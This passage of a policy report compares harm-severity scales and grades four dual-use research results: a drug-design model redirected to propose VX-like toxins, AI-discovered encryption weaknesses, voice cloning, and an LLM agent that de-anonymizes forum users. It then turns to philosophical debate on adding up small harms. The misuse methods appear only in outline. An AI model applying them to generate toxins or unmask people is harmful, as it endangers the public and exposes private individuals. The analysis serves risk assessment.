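| 3 | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human help |

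Like the High and Critical levels in the *Preparedness Framework*, the tiers rank what a model can do rather than how much harm results. Help with a coordinated campaign against several organisations can fall in the lowest cyber tier, even if the campaign shuts down hospitals across a country.

OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm separately, as part of its wider risk analysis. The tiers are useful because specialists can test them without guessing how many people would die. However, the definitions don't ensure that Tier 3 for cyberattacks is as harmful as Tier 3 for weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over tests for other weapons because it thinks biological threats could be more severe, but the tiers can't show that difference. OpenAI is also still exploring how to assess harmful manipulation, so it has no settled levels for a reviewer interested in propaganda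 to use.

Anthropic separates harms by their effects and does not grade them. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, and impacts on individual autonomy. For each one, staff consider factors such as these seven:

- likelihood;
- scale;
- affected populations;
- duration;
- causality;
- the technology's contribution;
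- how feasible it is to mitigate the harm.

Anthropic gives no levels or weights for these factors and does not combine them into a score, so the result is a profile of each harm. One act can fall under several dimensions. Voice-cloning fraud, for example, can count as an economic harm because the victim loses money and a psychological harm because the victim no longer trusts a relative's voice. A scale that measured only money would leave out the psychological harm.

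Anthropic used this approach when it developed Claude's ability to operate a computer. Staff considered how people might misuse banking software for fraud, and communication tools for phishing or political influence. They set stricter rules for acting against misuse, and used layered summaries of activity to detect it while protecting users' privacy. They could do this without deciding whether fraud was worse than political influence. But Anthropic gives no unit for measuring fraud, so outsiders can't tell how much would delay a feature.

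### One queue of papers

A company can assign different harms to different teams, but a journal or laboratory may have only one review board, which has to decide which paper to examine first. Suppose three papers are waiting, and each would enable one of these hypothetical harms.

| Harm | Effect on each person | People affected | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on medical devices | Severe pain | 10,000 | One week |
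| Exposure of diagnoses | Lasting embarrassment at work | 1,000 | Never |
| Automated theft | $200 lost | 1 million | Three months |

Separate scales for medical harm, privacy harm and fraud would each grade one of these papers, but none would show which paper should come first.

Defenders of separate scales can reply that the board should compare the profiles case by case. It can examine a paper that could lead to thousands of deaths before one that could expose a mailing list, without deciding how many exposed email addresses equal one death. If one harm is graver, affects more people and is harder to repair, any sensible set of weights ranks it first.

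The three harms in the table are harder to order. Suppose the board treats severe pain as the gravest effect and the loss of $200 as the least grave, and decides that one harm is worse than another if it is worse in at least two columns. The attack on medical devices is then worse than the exposure, because it is graver and affects more people. The exposure is worse than the theft, because it is graver and lasts longer. But the theft is worse than the attack on medical devices, because it affects more people and lasts longer. The ranking is circular, so the paper the board puts first may depend on which two it compared first. The board could avoid this by deciding that gravity always matters most, but it would then be adopting a rule for ranking every kind of harm.

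The result can also depend on who the reviewers are. The US National Academies describe how the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and Microsoft drafted a report on a project involving AI and biology. Reviewers disagreed widely about the risk of publishing it, largely because some were willing to accept more risk than others. The most cautious tended to have the most influence, because the companies kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. These reviewers were discussing one report in one field, so a board comparing pain with theft would probably find it even harder to agree.

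Separate scales can at least reduce the number of hard choices. RAND's first form quickly clears projects that are unlikely to produce a hazard, and a similar check in each field would leave the board with fewer papers to compare. Many of the remaining papers would need different experts, so reviewing a paper about fraud, for example, need not delay one about viruses.

The board still has to choose between two papers when both need the same thing, such as money for outside reviewers. It can record its reasons and treat earlier decisions as precedents, as courts do. After enough decisions, someone could work out roughly how the board weighs one harm against another. This would be close to a common scale, but it would be based on real papers, and the board could still depart from it for an unusual paper.

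## Four research results graded on each scale

A board that compares papers case by case has to imagine what each one could lead to. Its ranking may depend on which scale it uses and on whether it imagines the worst outcome or the most likely one. Four results that researchers made public between 2022 and 2026 provide a test of this. They concern chemical weapons, encryption, voice cloning and identifying anonymous writers.

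For each result, the worst case is the largest harm it could plausibly lead to, assuming someone obtains or rediscovers whatever the researchers withheld. The expected case is the most likely outcome. The victim counts and dollar amounts are assumptions for comparing the scales, not forecasts. The grades are this report's own, and the scales' designers might grade the same cases differently.

### A drug-design model and toxic molecules

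The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory invited it to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons about how such tools might be misused. Its scientists had never considered this. They changed software that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it searched for them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

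Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described the experiment in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2022. They wanted it to be "a wake-up call" for companies like their own, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They withheld details of their approach from readers but showed them to the journal's reviewers. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. The article led to talks with the White House and a phone call from the FBI. Ekins thought it had made people take misuse more seriously, but still asked whether they should have published it at all.

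Nobody made or tested the new molecules. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and decided not to narrow down the list, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina told Chemistry World that some of the predictions were bound to be wrong, but he thought there was a real possibility that something on the list was more potent than VX. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool, but not that any particular new molecule was poisonous.

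Experts disagreed about how much this would help an attacker. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that a quick supply of candidates could still speed up the work. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more.

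In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) describe the barriers that remain after the design stage, including manufacture, testing and deployment. They sort attackers into ordinary people, knowledgeable groups with some equipment, and organisations with the resources of a state. The cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 belongs to the middle group.

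The worst case assumes that a group with a state's resources gets past every barrier, that one of the new molecules is as toxic as predicted, and that a single attack kills 3,000 people. In the expected case, nobody is hurt. This assumes that nobody gets beyond the design stage, because anyone able to make such a weapon could already make a known one.

### Weaknesses in the encryption now in use

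Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and should also withstand attacks by quantum computers.

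The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings. They told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They defended the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing the research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, but they moved the switch of their own systems, which had been several years away, up to the first half of 2027.

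Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes one attack on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any deployed system, so readers could study them without being able to use them against anyone's data.

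Because the December findings are secret, outsiders have to rely on officials who have seen more. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

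*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, though, the National Security Agency told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The two messages are compatible if the agency thinks an attack is unlikely now but would be very damaging.

Both cases assume that the weaknesses would let an attacker read and forge protected messages, though the companies have not said so. In the worst case, a hostile state finds the weaknesses before the banks have switched and disrupts payments in several countries. The attack costs $300 billion and locks 50 million people out of their accounts for weeks, until the banks restore their money. In the expected case, an intelligence service reads the messages of 500 officials before they switch, with only temporary damage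 to the people concerned. Neither case includes encrypted data that someone has already copied and might decrypt later.

### Copying a voice from 15 seconds of speech

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, in late 2022. It used the model for preset voices in its own products but held back a broader release, citing "the potential for synthetic voice misuse" (quoted in FlowingData, 2024). OpenAI wanted to run small tests and discuss how society might adapt before deciding whether to offer the tool widely.

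OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* adds that the company showed the prototype to senior policymakers in several countries. When OpenAI introduced spoken conversations with ChatGPT in September 2023, it limited Voice Engine to that use because of the new risks.

A method can remain available even when a company withholds a product that uses it. *VALL-E 2* (2024), a paper on a Microsoft speech system, reports that the system matched human speech on two standard benchmarks and describes the two improvements that made this possible. The paper suggests that the system could help people who have lost their speech to illness. A skilled team could try to build something similar from such papers without access to either company's model.

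In the worst case, criminals get a tool of this quality and use it for five years to take an average of $4,000 from each of 2 million people, or $8 billion in all. The victims suffer lasting hardship because they never get their money back. In the expected case, criminals can already copy voices well enough with other tools, so a wider release of this one adds only 1,000 victims, who lose $5,000 each, or $5 million in total. Their banks repay them within a few months.

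### Naming anonymous writers

Many people write online under invented names and assume that nobody will bother to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models had made that assumption unsafe. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After removing names and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent that could search the web.

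The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%. It gave a wrong name 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator could take hours.

A second method worked on larger collections, matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the method found 45.1% of the matches. An older statistical technique found 0.1%.

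Those users had linked their accounts themselves, so they had probably been less careful than someone who needed to stay hidden, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their much harder tests, they tried to match Reddit users across film forums by their opinions of films, and found only 2.8% at the same standard of accuracy. People who wrote more were easier to identify. With 90% of its answers right, the method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

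They also tested the agent on transcripts in which scientists had talked to Anthropic about their work. Anthropic had removed some details to protect the participants. The agent correctly named nine of the 33 scientists who discussed past research, as far as the researchers could tell from their own checks.

Lermen and colleagues published these results, arguing that any moderately sophisticated attacker could already do the same with public models and that not publishing would leave users unaware and unprotected. They withheld the agent, its exact prompts, the matching code and the processed data because they feared that releasing the code would make an attack trivial. They doubted that AI companies could block such attacks, because the separate steps look like ordinary requests to summarise, search or rank.

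For the worst case, suppose a government tries to identify a million anonymous critics. Even at $4 each, this would cost $4 million. Lermen and colleagues estimate from another Reddit test that their method would find about 35% of matches among a million candidates, with 90% of its answers right, though they warn that this is a coarse extrapolation. If it held, and every critic were among the candidates, the government would correctly name 350,000 people and wrongly name about 39,000. If it then jailed one in twenty of those it named, it would jail about 19,000 people, including some 1,900 who never wrote the posts.

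In the expected case, harassers use the method to name 800 people. Most receive unpleasant messages for a while, but ten have to move house and suffer lasting effects.

### The grades

The mass-death column uses OpenAI's threshold (thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and California's lower one (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident). It applies only the figures, because California's law would exclude some of these cases on other grounds.

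The next column uses Leslie and colleagues' points for gravity and breadth, but not likelihood. The common-table column gives the highest level a result reaches in the MIT table for physical harm, money, privacy or democratic norms. The last column uses a different measure for each result: for chemical threats, OpenAI's tiers; for software flaws, CVSS damage ratings; for fraud, dollars; and for privacy, the number of people named.

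| Result and case | Mass death and large losses | Harm to each person | One common table | Separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules, worst | Above both thresholds | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | Level 4 | Tier 3 |
| Toxic molecules, expected | Below both | No victims | Level 1 | Tier 1 |
| Encryption, worst | Above both thresholds | 2 + 2 = 4 | Level 5 | High damage |
| Encryption, expected | Below both | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Level 2 | High damage |
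| Voice cloning, worst | Below both | 3 + 2 = 5 | Level 4 | $8 billion |
| Voice cloning, expected | Below both | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Level 3 | $5 million |
| Naming writers, worst | Below both | 4 + 1 = 5 | Level 3 | 389,000 people |
| Naming writers, expected | Below both | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | Level 2 | 800 people |

The gravity score for naming writers depends on the people who suffer most. In the worst case, these are the 19,000 prisoners, because loss of liberty scores the full 4 points. In the expected case, they are the ten people who have to move.

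The separate scales do not produce an overall ranking of the four results, which is what their supporters intend. The encryption rating is the same in both cases because CVSS does not count victims. Nobody outside the companies could calculate a full CVSS score for these weaknesses, since it also depends on how hard they are to exploit, which the companies have kept secret.

### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

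Which results rank as worst depends largely on the scale. The mass-death thresholds place the toxic molecules and the encryption attack above the other two. The points for harm to each person reverse that order, with voice cloning and the naming of writers tied for first, the molecules third and encryption last. The common table places encryption first and the naming of writers last.

Encryption moves from first to last because of the assumption that the banks restore everyone's money. The damage is then temporary, so it scores 2 for gravity. If customers lost their savings permanently, gravity would rise to 3 and the total to 5, equal to the highest scores. The attack would stay on level 5 of the MIT table either way.

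The encryption attack also ranks above 3,000 deaths on the MIT table, while both count as severe under OpenAI's threshold. These grades for the attack assume a loss of $300 billion. If the loss were $9 billion, the attack would drop to level 4 on the MIT table, tying with the deaths, and would fall below OpenAI's threshold but still pass California's.

The grades for the anonymous writers depend heavily on the assumption that the government jails people. If it only questioned the 389,000 people it had named and then let them go, the gravity would fall from 4 to 2 and the total from 5 to 3.5, the lowest of the four worst cases. The other grades would probably stay the same. Imprisonment does not count towards the mass-death thresholds because it is neither a death nor an injury, and the privacy column of the MIT table counts everyone whose data is exposed, whatever happens to them afterwards.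 The full MIT table has a column for human rights, which might give the imprisonment a higher level. A grader might also choose level 4 for democratic norms if the arrests amounted to the breakdown of a democracy.

The points also rank the voice-cloning fraud above the chemical attack, by 5 to 4.5. A death scores one point more than a theft, but the fraud's 2 million victims add 1.5 points more for breadth than the attack's 3,000 dead. Here the reversal comes from adding gravity and breadth. Someone who applied the UN criteria without points could compare gravity first, which would put the deaths well ahead.

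Fraud stays below the mass-death thresholds partly because California counts each incident separately. The $8 billion total for all the thefts would exceed California's figure but remain far below OpenAI's.

The scales rank the expected cases more similarly. All three that allow a comparison put the toxic molecules last or tied for last, because the expected case has no victims. But the points put the naming of writers first, because ten people suffer lasting harm, while the MIT table puts voice cloning first, because $5 million is enough for level 3. All the expected cases fall below both mass-death thresholds, so a board that used only those thresholds would have no reason to look at one paper before another.

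### How much depends on the case

The grade for the toxic molecules depends more on whether the worst or the expected case is graded than on which scale is used. Between the worst case and the expected one, they fall from level 4 to level 1 in the MIT table, and from above both mass-death thresholds to no harm. Voice cloning falls by only one level. A board using the MIT table would therefore examine the encryption research first if it graded worst cases, but voice cloning first if it graded expected cases.

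The expected case also depends on what counts as a harm. The encryption grade leaves out what organisations spend on switching early. If switching early cost them an extra $100 million in total, and a grader counted that as a loss, the expected case would rise from level 2 to level 4 and overtake voice cloning. It seems fairer to treat the spending as a cost of prevention, because it protects the organisations and many of them had to replace their encryption by 2030 anyway.

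The most likely outcome is different from the average outcome. If a result has a 1% chance of killing 3,000 people and otherwise kills nobody, the most likely number of deaths is zero, but the average is 30. With a chance *p* of the worst case, and assuming that the expected case happens otherwise, the average loss is

*p* × worst-case loss + (1 − *p*) × expected-case loss

The next table applies this to the main loss in each case and gives the matching MIT level. It uses the same invented probability for all four results.

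| Chance of the worst case | Toxic molecules | Encryption | Voice cloning | Naming writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 deaths (level 3) | $3 billion (level 4) | $85 million (level 3) | 4,700 people named (level 3) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 deaths (no level fits) | $3 million (level 3) | $5.1 million (level 3) | 804 people named (level 2) |

At a probability of 1 in 100, the toxic molecules no longer rank last, although most likely nobody would die. At 1 in 100,000, the average is a small fraction of a death. Voice cloning stays on level 3 in both rows because its grade comes mostly from harm that is likely to happen anyway.

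The four worst cases would differ in likelihood, and the evidence for how likely each one is varies in strength. Lermen and colleagues have already identified real people at a known price, so the main uncertainties are whether the method works on a million cautious writers and what a government would do with the names. For the chemical attack, nobody has shown that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted, and an attacker would still have to make and use one. Two worst cases can get similar grades even though one requires several more unproven steps, so a board could list those steps beside each grade.

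The researchers seem to have considered different scenarios when deciding what to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI saw no immediate threat but withheld almost everything, which makes sense if they were considering the worst a hostile state could do. Lermen and colleagues weighed only the extra risk from publication, and thought it small because attackers already had the tools. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published the warning but withheld the details, even though they had no proof that any of the new molecules would work.

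## Whether many small harms add up to a severe one

Suppose criminals use a new AI method to steal $60 from each of 50 million people, or $3 billion in total. Most victims are annoyed for a day, and some never notice. Suppose another research result helps someone release a gas that kills 60 people. The gas attack meets California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The thefts would not meet it if thousands of gangs carried them out over several years, because no single incident would come near $1 billion.

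Someone might rank the thefts below the gas attack because nobody can find 50 million tiny losses or show which paper led to them. Better records would weaken that practical reason. They might instead have the moral reason that no victim of the thefts lost anything comparable to a life, which would remain true even with a perfect count.

### How much fraud there is, and how much involves AI

Fraud is the easiest diffuse harm to count because victims lose a definite sum. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from internet crime at $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for about $17.7 billion of this.

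Of roughly a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI. Losses in those cases came to $893 million, 4.3% of the total. Most of that money, $632 million, went to investment scams, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million.

The true share could be higher or lower than 4.3%. All investment scams cost $8.6 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between that figure and $632 million as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap could also mean that most scammers didn't use AI. Even those who did might have stolen the money without it.

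AI-linked cases are also a small share of reported fraud in Britain. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body UK Finance, records £1.28 billion stolen in 4.06 million cases in 2025. The City of London Police, who lead on fraud nationally, received 956 reports in the year to March 2026 in which victims identified AI as a factor, with losses of £9.6 million, up from 193 reports and £1.2 million a year earlier. Investment fraud alone cost victims £879.8 million in 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026).

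None of these totals can be traced to a published paper, so the share of fraud that comes from any particular AI paper is unknown. The FBI sorts its AI-related complaints by type of crime, and the British police rely on what victims noticed, such as a cloned voice or a fake video. Neither figure shows which program the criminals used, let alone the research behind it.

National totals also don't show how much each person lost. *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026), written for the British government, uses a household survey to estimate losses, so it includes thefts that victims never report. Average losses differ widely between sources because each counts something different.

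| Source | What it counts | Total | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints about internet crime, 2025 | $20.877 billion | $20,699 |
| UK Finance | Cards and accounts defrauded, 2025 | £1.28 billion | £315 |
| Cornwell and Watkins | Frauds against individuals in England and Wales, year to March 2024 | £3.2 billion | £1,008 |

Britain's statistics office, the ONS, broke down losses by size using the same survey a year later. About 3 million frauds involved a loss. The victim lost less than £250 in 70% of them, £250 to £999 in 19%, and £1,000 or more in 11%, including 1% with losses of at least £10,000.

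By a rough calculation, the largest 11% of losses came to more than the smallest 70%. The smallest 70% were 2.1 million frauds of less than £250 each, which add up to less than £525 million. The top 1% were 30,000 frauds that cost at least £300 million in total, and the next 10% cost at least another £300 million. Much of the harm that looks diffuse in a national total was therefore serious for the people who suffered it.

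### Headaches and lives

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether enough small harms can outweigh a death. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, imagines a vast number of people whose mild headaches will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. Many people think that no number of headaches could justify the killing. Norcross argues that some number could, at least for a consequentialist, meaning someone who judges acts by how good or bad their results are. The argument climbs in steps:

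1. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but enough headaches are worse than one sprain. Otherwise a single sprain would be worse than headaches for billions of people.
2. In the same way, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle.
3. Further steps lead up to mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death.
4. If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Enough headaches are therefore worse than one death.

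Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step in the argument. They could hold that a death is worse than any number of lesser harms, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. They could instead deny step 4, which philosophers call the transitivity of "worse than". Norcross illustrates the problem with denying it using a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If each outcome is worse than one of the others, the driver has no acceptable choice. A grading scale would fail too, because putting levels in a single order requires transitivity.

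The chain also has to reach death in a finite number of steps. A series of harms could keep getting worse without becoming as bad as death, just as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... keeps rising without reaching 1. Carlson (2008) concludes in *Aggregating harms* that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year at the expense of convenience, yet few people think the country is obliged to impose one. Carlson finds the analogy dubious. One difference is that most people who risk a crash also benefit from faster journeys, whereas fraud victims get nothing in return.

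A later argument compares both deaths and headaches with small risks of death. If five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, five will die on average, so one death seems better than all of them running the risk. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, thinks most people would also say that five million such risks are better than five million day-long headaches. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches. A critic can answer that accepting a tiny risk to avoid your own headache is different from letting someone else die to spare you one.

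### Comparing people one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example is a case against adding up small harms. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should do it, however many people are watching. On his theory, we must be able to justify a rule to each person separately. No viewer's complaint about missing a few minutes of football is as strong as Jones's complaint about the pain, and the viewers can't pool their complaints.

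A contributor to *Moral categories and consequentialism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that someone who judges acts by their results can also believe that Jones's agony is worse than any amount of missed football. On this view, the case is no objection to consequentialism as such, and the disagreement is about how to add up harms.

When harms are equally serious, Scanlon would prevent the greater number, so he would save two lives rather than one. The harder cases involve harms that are both serious but unequal. *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation* (Zhang 2024) quotes Scanlon's later admission that the part of his book on this problem seemed to him "least satisfactory".

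In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) seeks a middle position between adding up all claims and adding up none. Many people would save a large group from becoming permanently bedridden rather than one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle fits both judgements by adding up only the claims that are close enough in strength to the strongest claim against them, and giving the rest no weight.

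*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) proposes a test for whether a smaller harm is close enough in severity to a larger one to count against it. We imagine that the person facing the smaller harm must choose between avoiding it and saving a stranger from the larger one. If we could sympathise with that person for putting their own claim first, the claim counts. Most of us could sympathise with someone who kept the use of their legs rather than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

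Patrick Tomlin argues in *On Limited Aggregation* that views of this kind are inconsistent, while Mann defends them in *The relevance view*. A review board that applied such a view could end up ranking papers in a circle. Suppose one paper would lead to a death, a second would leave 1,000 people unable to walk, and a third would make ten million people ill for a month. Suppose also that a month's illness is close enough in severity to count against losing the ability to walk, but not against death. The third paper is then worse than the second, the second is worse than the first, and the first is worse than the third.

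Adding the same harm to two papers can also reverse their order. Suppose the month-long illnesses from one paper outweigh the paralysis from the other, and the board then learns that each paper would also cause one death. On a simple version of the view, the board now has to compare every claim with a death. The illnesses are too minor to count beside a death but the paralysis is not, so the paper that causes paralysis becomes the worse one, although both got worse by the same amount. This could happen in practice, because research results often lead to several harms at once.

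### Fraud, privacy and trust

On Norcross's reasoning, enough $60 thefts would be worse than 60 deaths, though his argument doesn't establish whether 50 million is enough. On Scanlon's view, the thefts can't outweigh even one death. Voorhoeve's test gives the same answer, since few of us would sympathise with someone who kept $60 rather than save a life. But the thefts can still be added up and weighed against smaller harms. If the rival paper would cost 1,000 people $200 each, the $60 losses are close enough in size to those losses to be added up, and they are far worse in total.

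The answer changes when some victims lose much more than others. A grader using Voorhoeve's test might set aside the 2.1 million British frauds that cost less than £250 but count many of the 30,000 that cost £10,000 or more, because losing one's savings can mean losing a home. Even a small loss can be serious, and a victim who needed $60 for a week's food or medicine has a much stronger claim than the amount suggests.

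Governments often add harms together without taking a position in this debate. Cornwell and Watkins put the emotional harm of fraud to individuals at £1.9 billion. For each kind of distress, they multiplied the chance of suffering it by the loss in quality of life, its duration in years, and £70,000, the British government's value for a year in full health. Under this formula, a million people who each lose a thousandth of a healthy year count the same as 1,000 people who each lose a whole one. Norcross could accept that, but Scanlon and Voorhoeve would want to know how much each person lost. The effects appear to be very uneven. In the ONS survey, victims reported shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of frauds, and in 40% they said the fraud had not affected them at all.

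Privacy complicates this, because small disclosures about one person can add up. In the tests on Reddit, people who had written about more films were much easier to identify. No single comment did any harm, but together they could expose someone who needed to stay hidden. All three philosophers can count this as one grave harm, because it falls on one person. They would disagree about a leak of two million diagnoses in which one patient loses a job and almost everyone else is only mildly embarrassed. Norcross would add up the embarrassment, while Scanlon would look first at the patient who lost the job.

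Trust may be lost in steps too small for anyone to notice. Norcross discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man who wears a device that gives him electric shocks. It has 1,001 settings, and he gets $10,000 each time he moves up one. He never feels a difference between neighbouring settings, but by the end he would give back all the money to escape the pain. Norcross replies that some of the steps must have made a difference, even if the man couldn't detect it, because otherwise he would feel as well at the last setting as at the first. Likewise, one more faked news report may not change anyone's mind in a way a survey could detect, but thousands of them could still have an effect.

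Many small acts can also cause a few large harms. Norcross points out that faster driving burns more fuel and adds to air pollution, and cites a 1996 estimate that pollution might kill 64,000 Americans early each year. Each driver contributes very little to those deaths. False medical advice could cause harm in the same way if a million people read it and only a few refused a treatment they needed. Scanlon and Voorhoeve can count such deaths as readily as Norcross can. The three disagree only about harm that stays small for everybody, such as the time people spend checking whether a video is real.

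### Where the rules draw the line

Under California's single-incident rule, the grade depends on how the criminals organise themselves. If one program empties 50 million accounts overnight, the $3 billion might count as one incident, but if four unconnected gangs take $750 million each, every incident stays below the $1 billion threshold, even though the victims are no better off. The law would leave out most fraud anyway, because people direct it. The rule is practical in that an incident has a date and usually someone who can report it, so a regulator knows when a duty begins.

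MIT's tracker also grades single incidents. In its financial column, 50 million separate $60 thefts would each be negligible, but a single theft of the same total, $3 billion, would be severe. Adding up the tracker's entries wouldn't solve this problem, because the underlying database relies on voluntary reports and few people would report a $60 loss. MIT also grades incidents as negligible when no harm of a given type was reported, so a count of negligible incidents includes both small harms and cases where no harm of that type was reported.

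At the other extreme, a grader could treat all fraud as one harm. The UK Finance report includes an estimate by the company Nasdaq Verafin that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025. That would meet even OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost any paper that helps fraudsters would then look catastrophic, unless the grader estimated how much of the total that paper was responsible for.

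The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers at least one diffuse harm, harmful manipulation, which companies agree to assess in their most advanced models. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own *Preparedness Framework*, but it covers manipulation in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to meet the Code. OpenAI defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Such a campaign can do serious damage even if no single message does. It also doesn't have to reach 50 deaths or $1 billion to qualify, because OpenAI gives those figures only as examples.

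However, OpenAI still has no settled way to measure the risk, and expects that monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand. Researchers who publish a paper have no users to monitor, so a conference that adopted the EU's category would have to judge the harm before publication, without agreed levels.

### One paper among many causes

Critics of counting diffuse harms object that nobody can attribute them to one paper. A fraudulent call may depend on years of speech research, a commercial product, a stolen list of phone numbers and a bank with weak checks. If a reviewer blames the latest paper for all the money lost, the same loss could count against every earlier paper too.

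This objection is about what caused the harm, which is separate from how large the harm is. Suppose a tool that steals $100 million needs methods from all ten of a set of papers. Withholding any one paper would have prevented the whole loss. If any one of the papers would have been enough to build the tool, withholding a single paper would have prevented nothing. The papers' responsibility is very different in the two cases, but the victims lose $100 million in both.

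Norcross also argues that it makes no moral difference that nobody can tell which of the people who died on the roads would have lived under a lower speed limit. He imagines that accidents at power plants have killed almost everyone in New York. In one version, the governor has the few survivors rounded up, records their names and kills them. In the other, the governor drops a hydrogen bomb on the city, so nobody can ever find out who had survived. The bombing is no better than the first killings, even though its victims are unknown.

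A reviewer may also not know how many victims a paper would add. Researchers can compare deaths under different speed limits, but there may be nothing to compare for a new method of voice cloning. The reviewer can still give a range. If a paper raised the FBI's total by 0.001%, victims would lose about $209,000 more a year, which is level 2 in the MIT table. An increase of 0.1% would be about $21 million, or level 3, and an increase of 1% would be about $209 million, or level 4. A range that wide doesn't help much in ranking papers, but it is more accurate than recording the harm as zero because nobody can trace it.

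### Yearly totals and losses per person

Better statistics could narrow the range. According to its table for victims over 60, the FBI did not record AI as a factor in 2023 or 2024, so the 2025 data give a starting point but no trend. The fivefold rise in British reports may partly reflect victims' growing awareness of AI. To avoid relying on victims to recognize AI, investigators could check a random sample of cases each year for cloned voices and machine-written messages. If frauds that used cloned voices rose sharply after a method came out, while similar frauds without them did not, that would be some evidence that the method had contributed.

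The totals would also need a finer breakdown by cause. Cornwell and Watkins estimated the full cost of fraud, including prevention and policing, at £14.4 billion, but could not split that figure by type of fraud. They also cite an estimate that victims report only 14% of frauds to the authorities, so police figures alone would miss most of the small losses.

Figures for harm per person matter as much as the total. A loss of $3 billion could mean $60 from each of 50 million people or $50,000 from each of 60,000. Norcross, Scanlon and Voorhoeve could all regard the second case as a grave harm, and they disagree only about the first. If statistical offices reported how many victims lost more than a month's income and how many were still in difficulty a year later, a reviewer could see how much of the total comes from small losses, whose combined severity is disputed.

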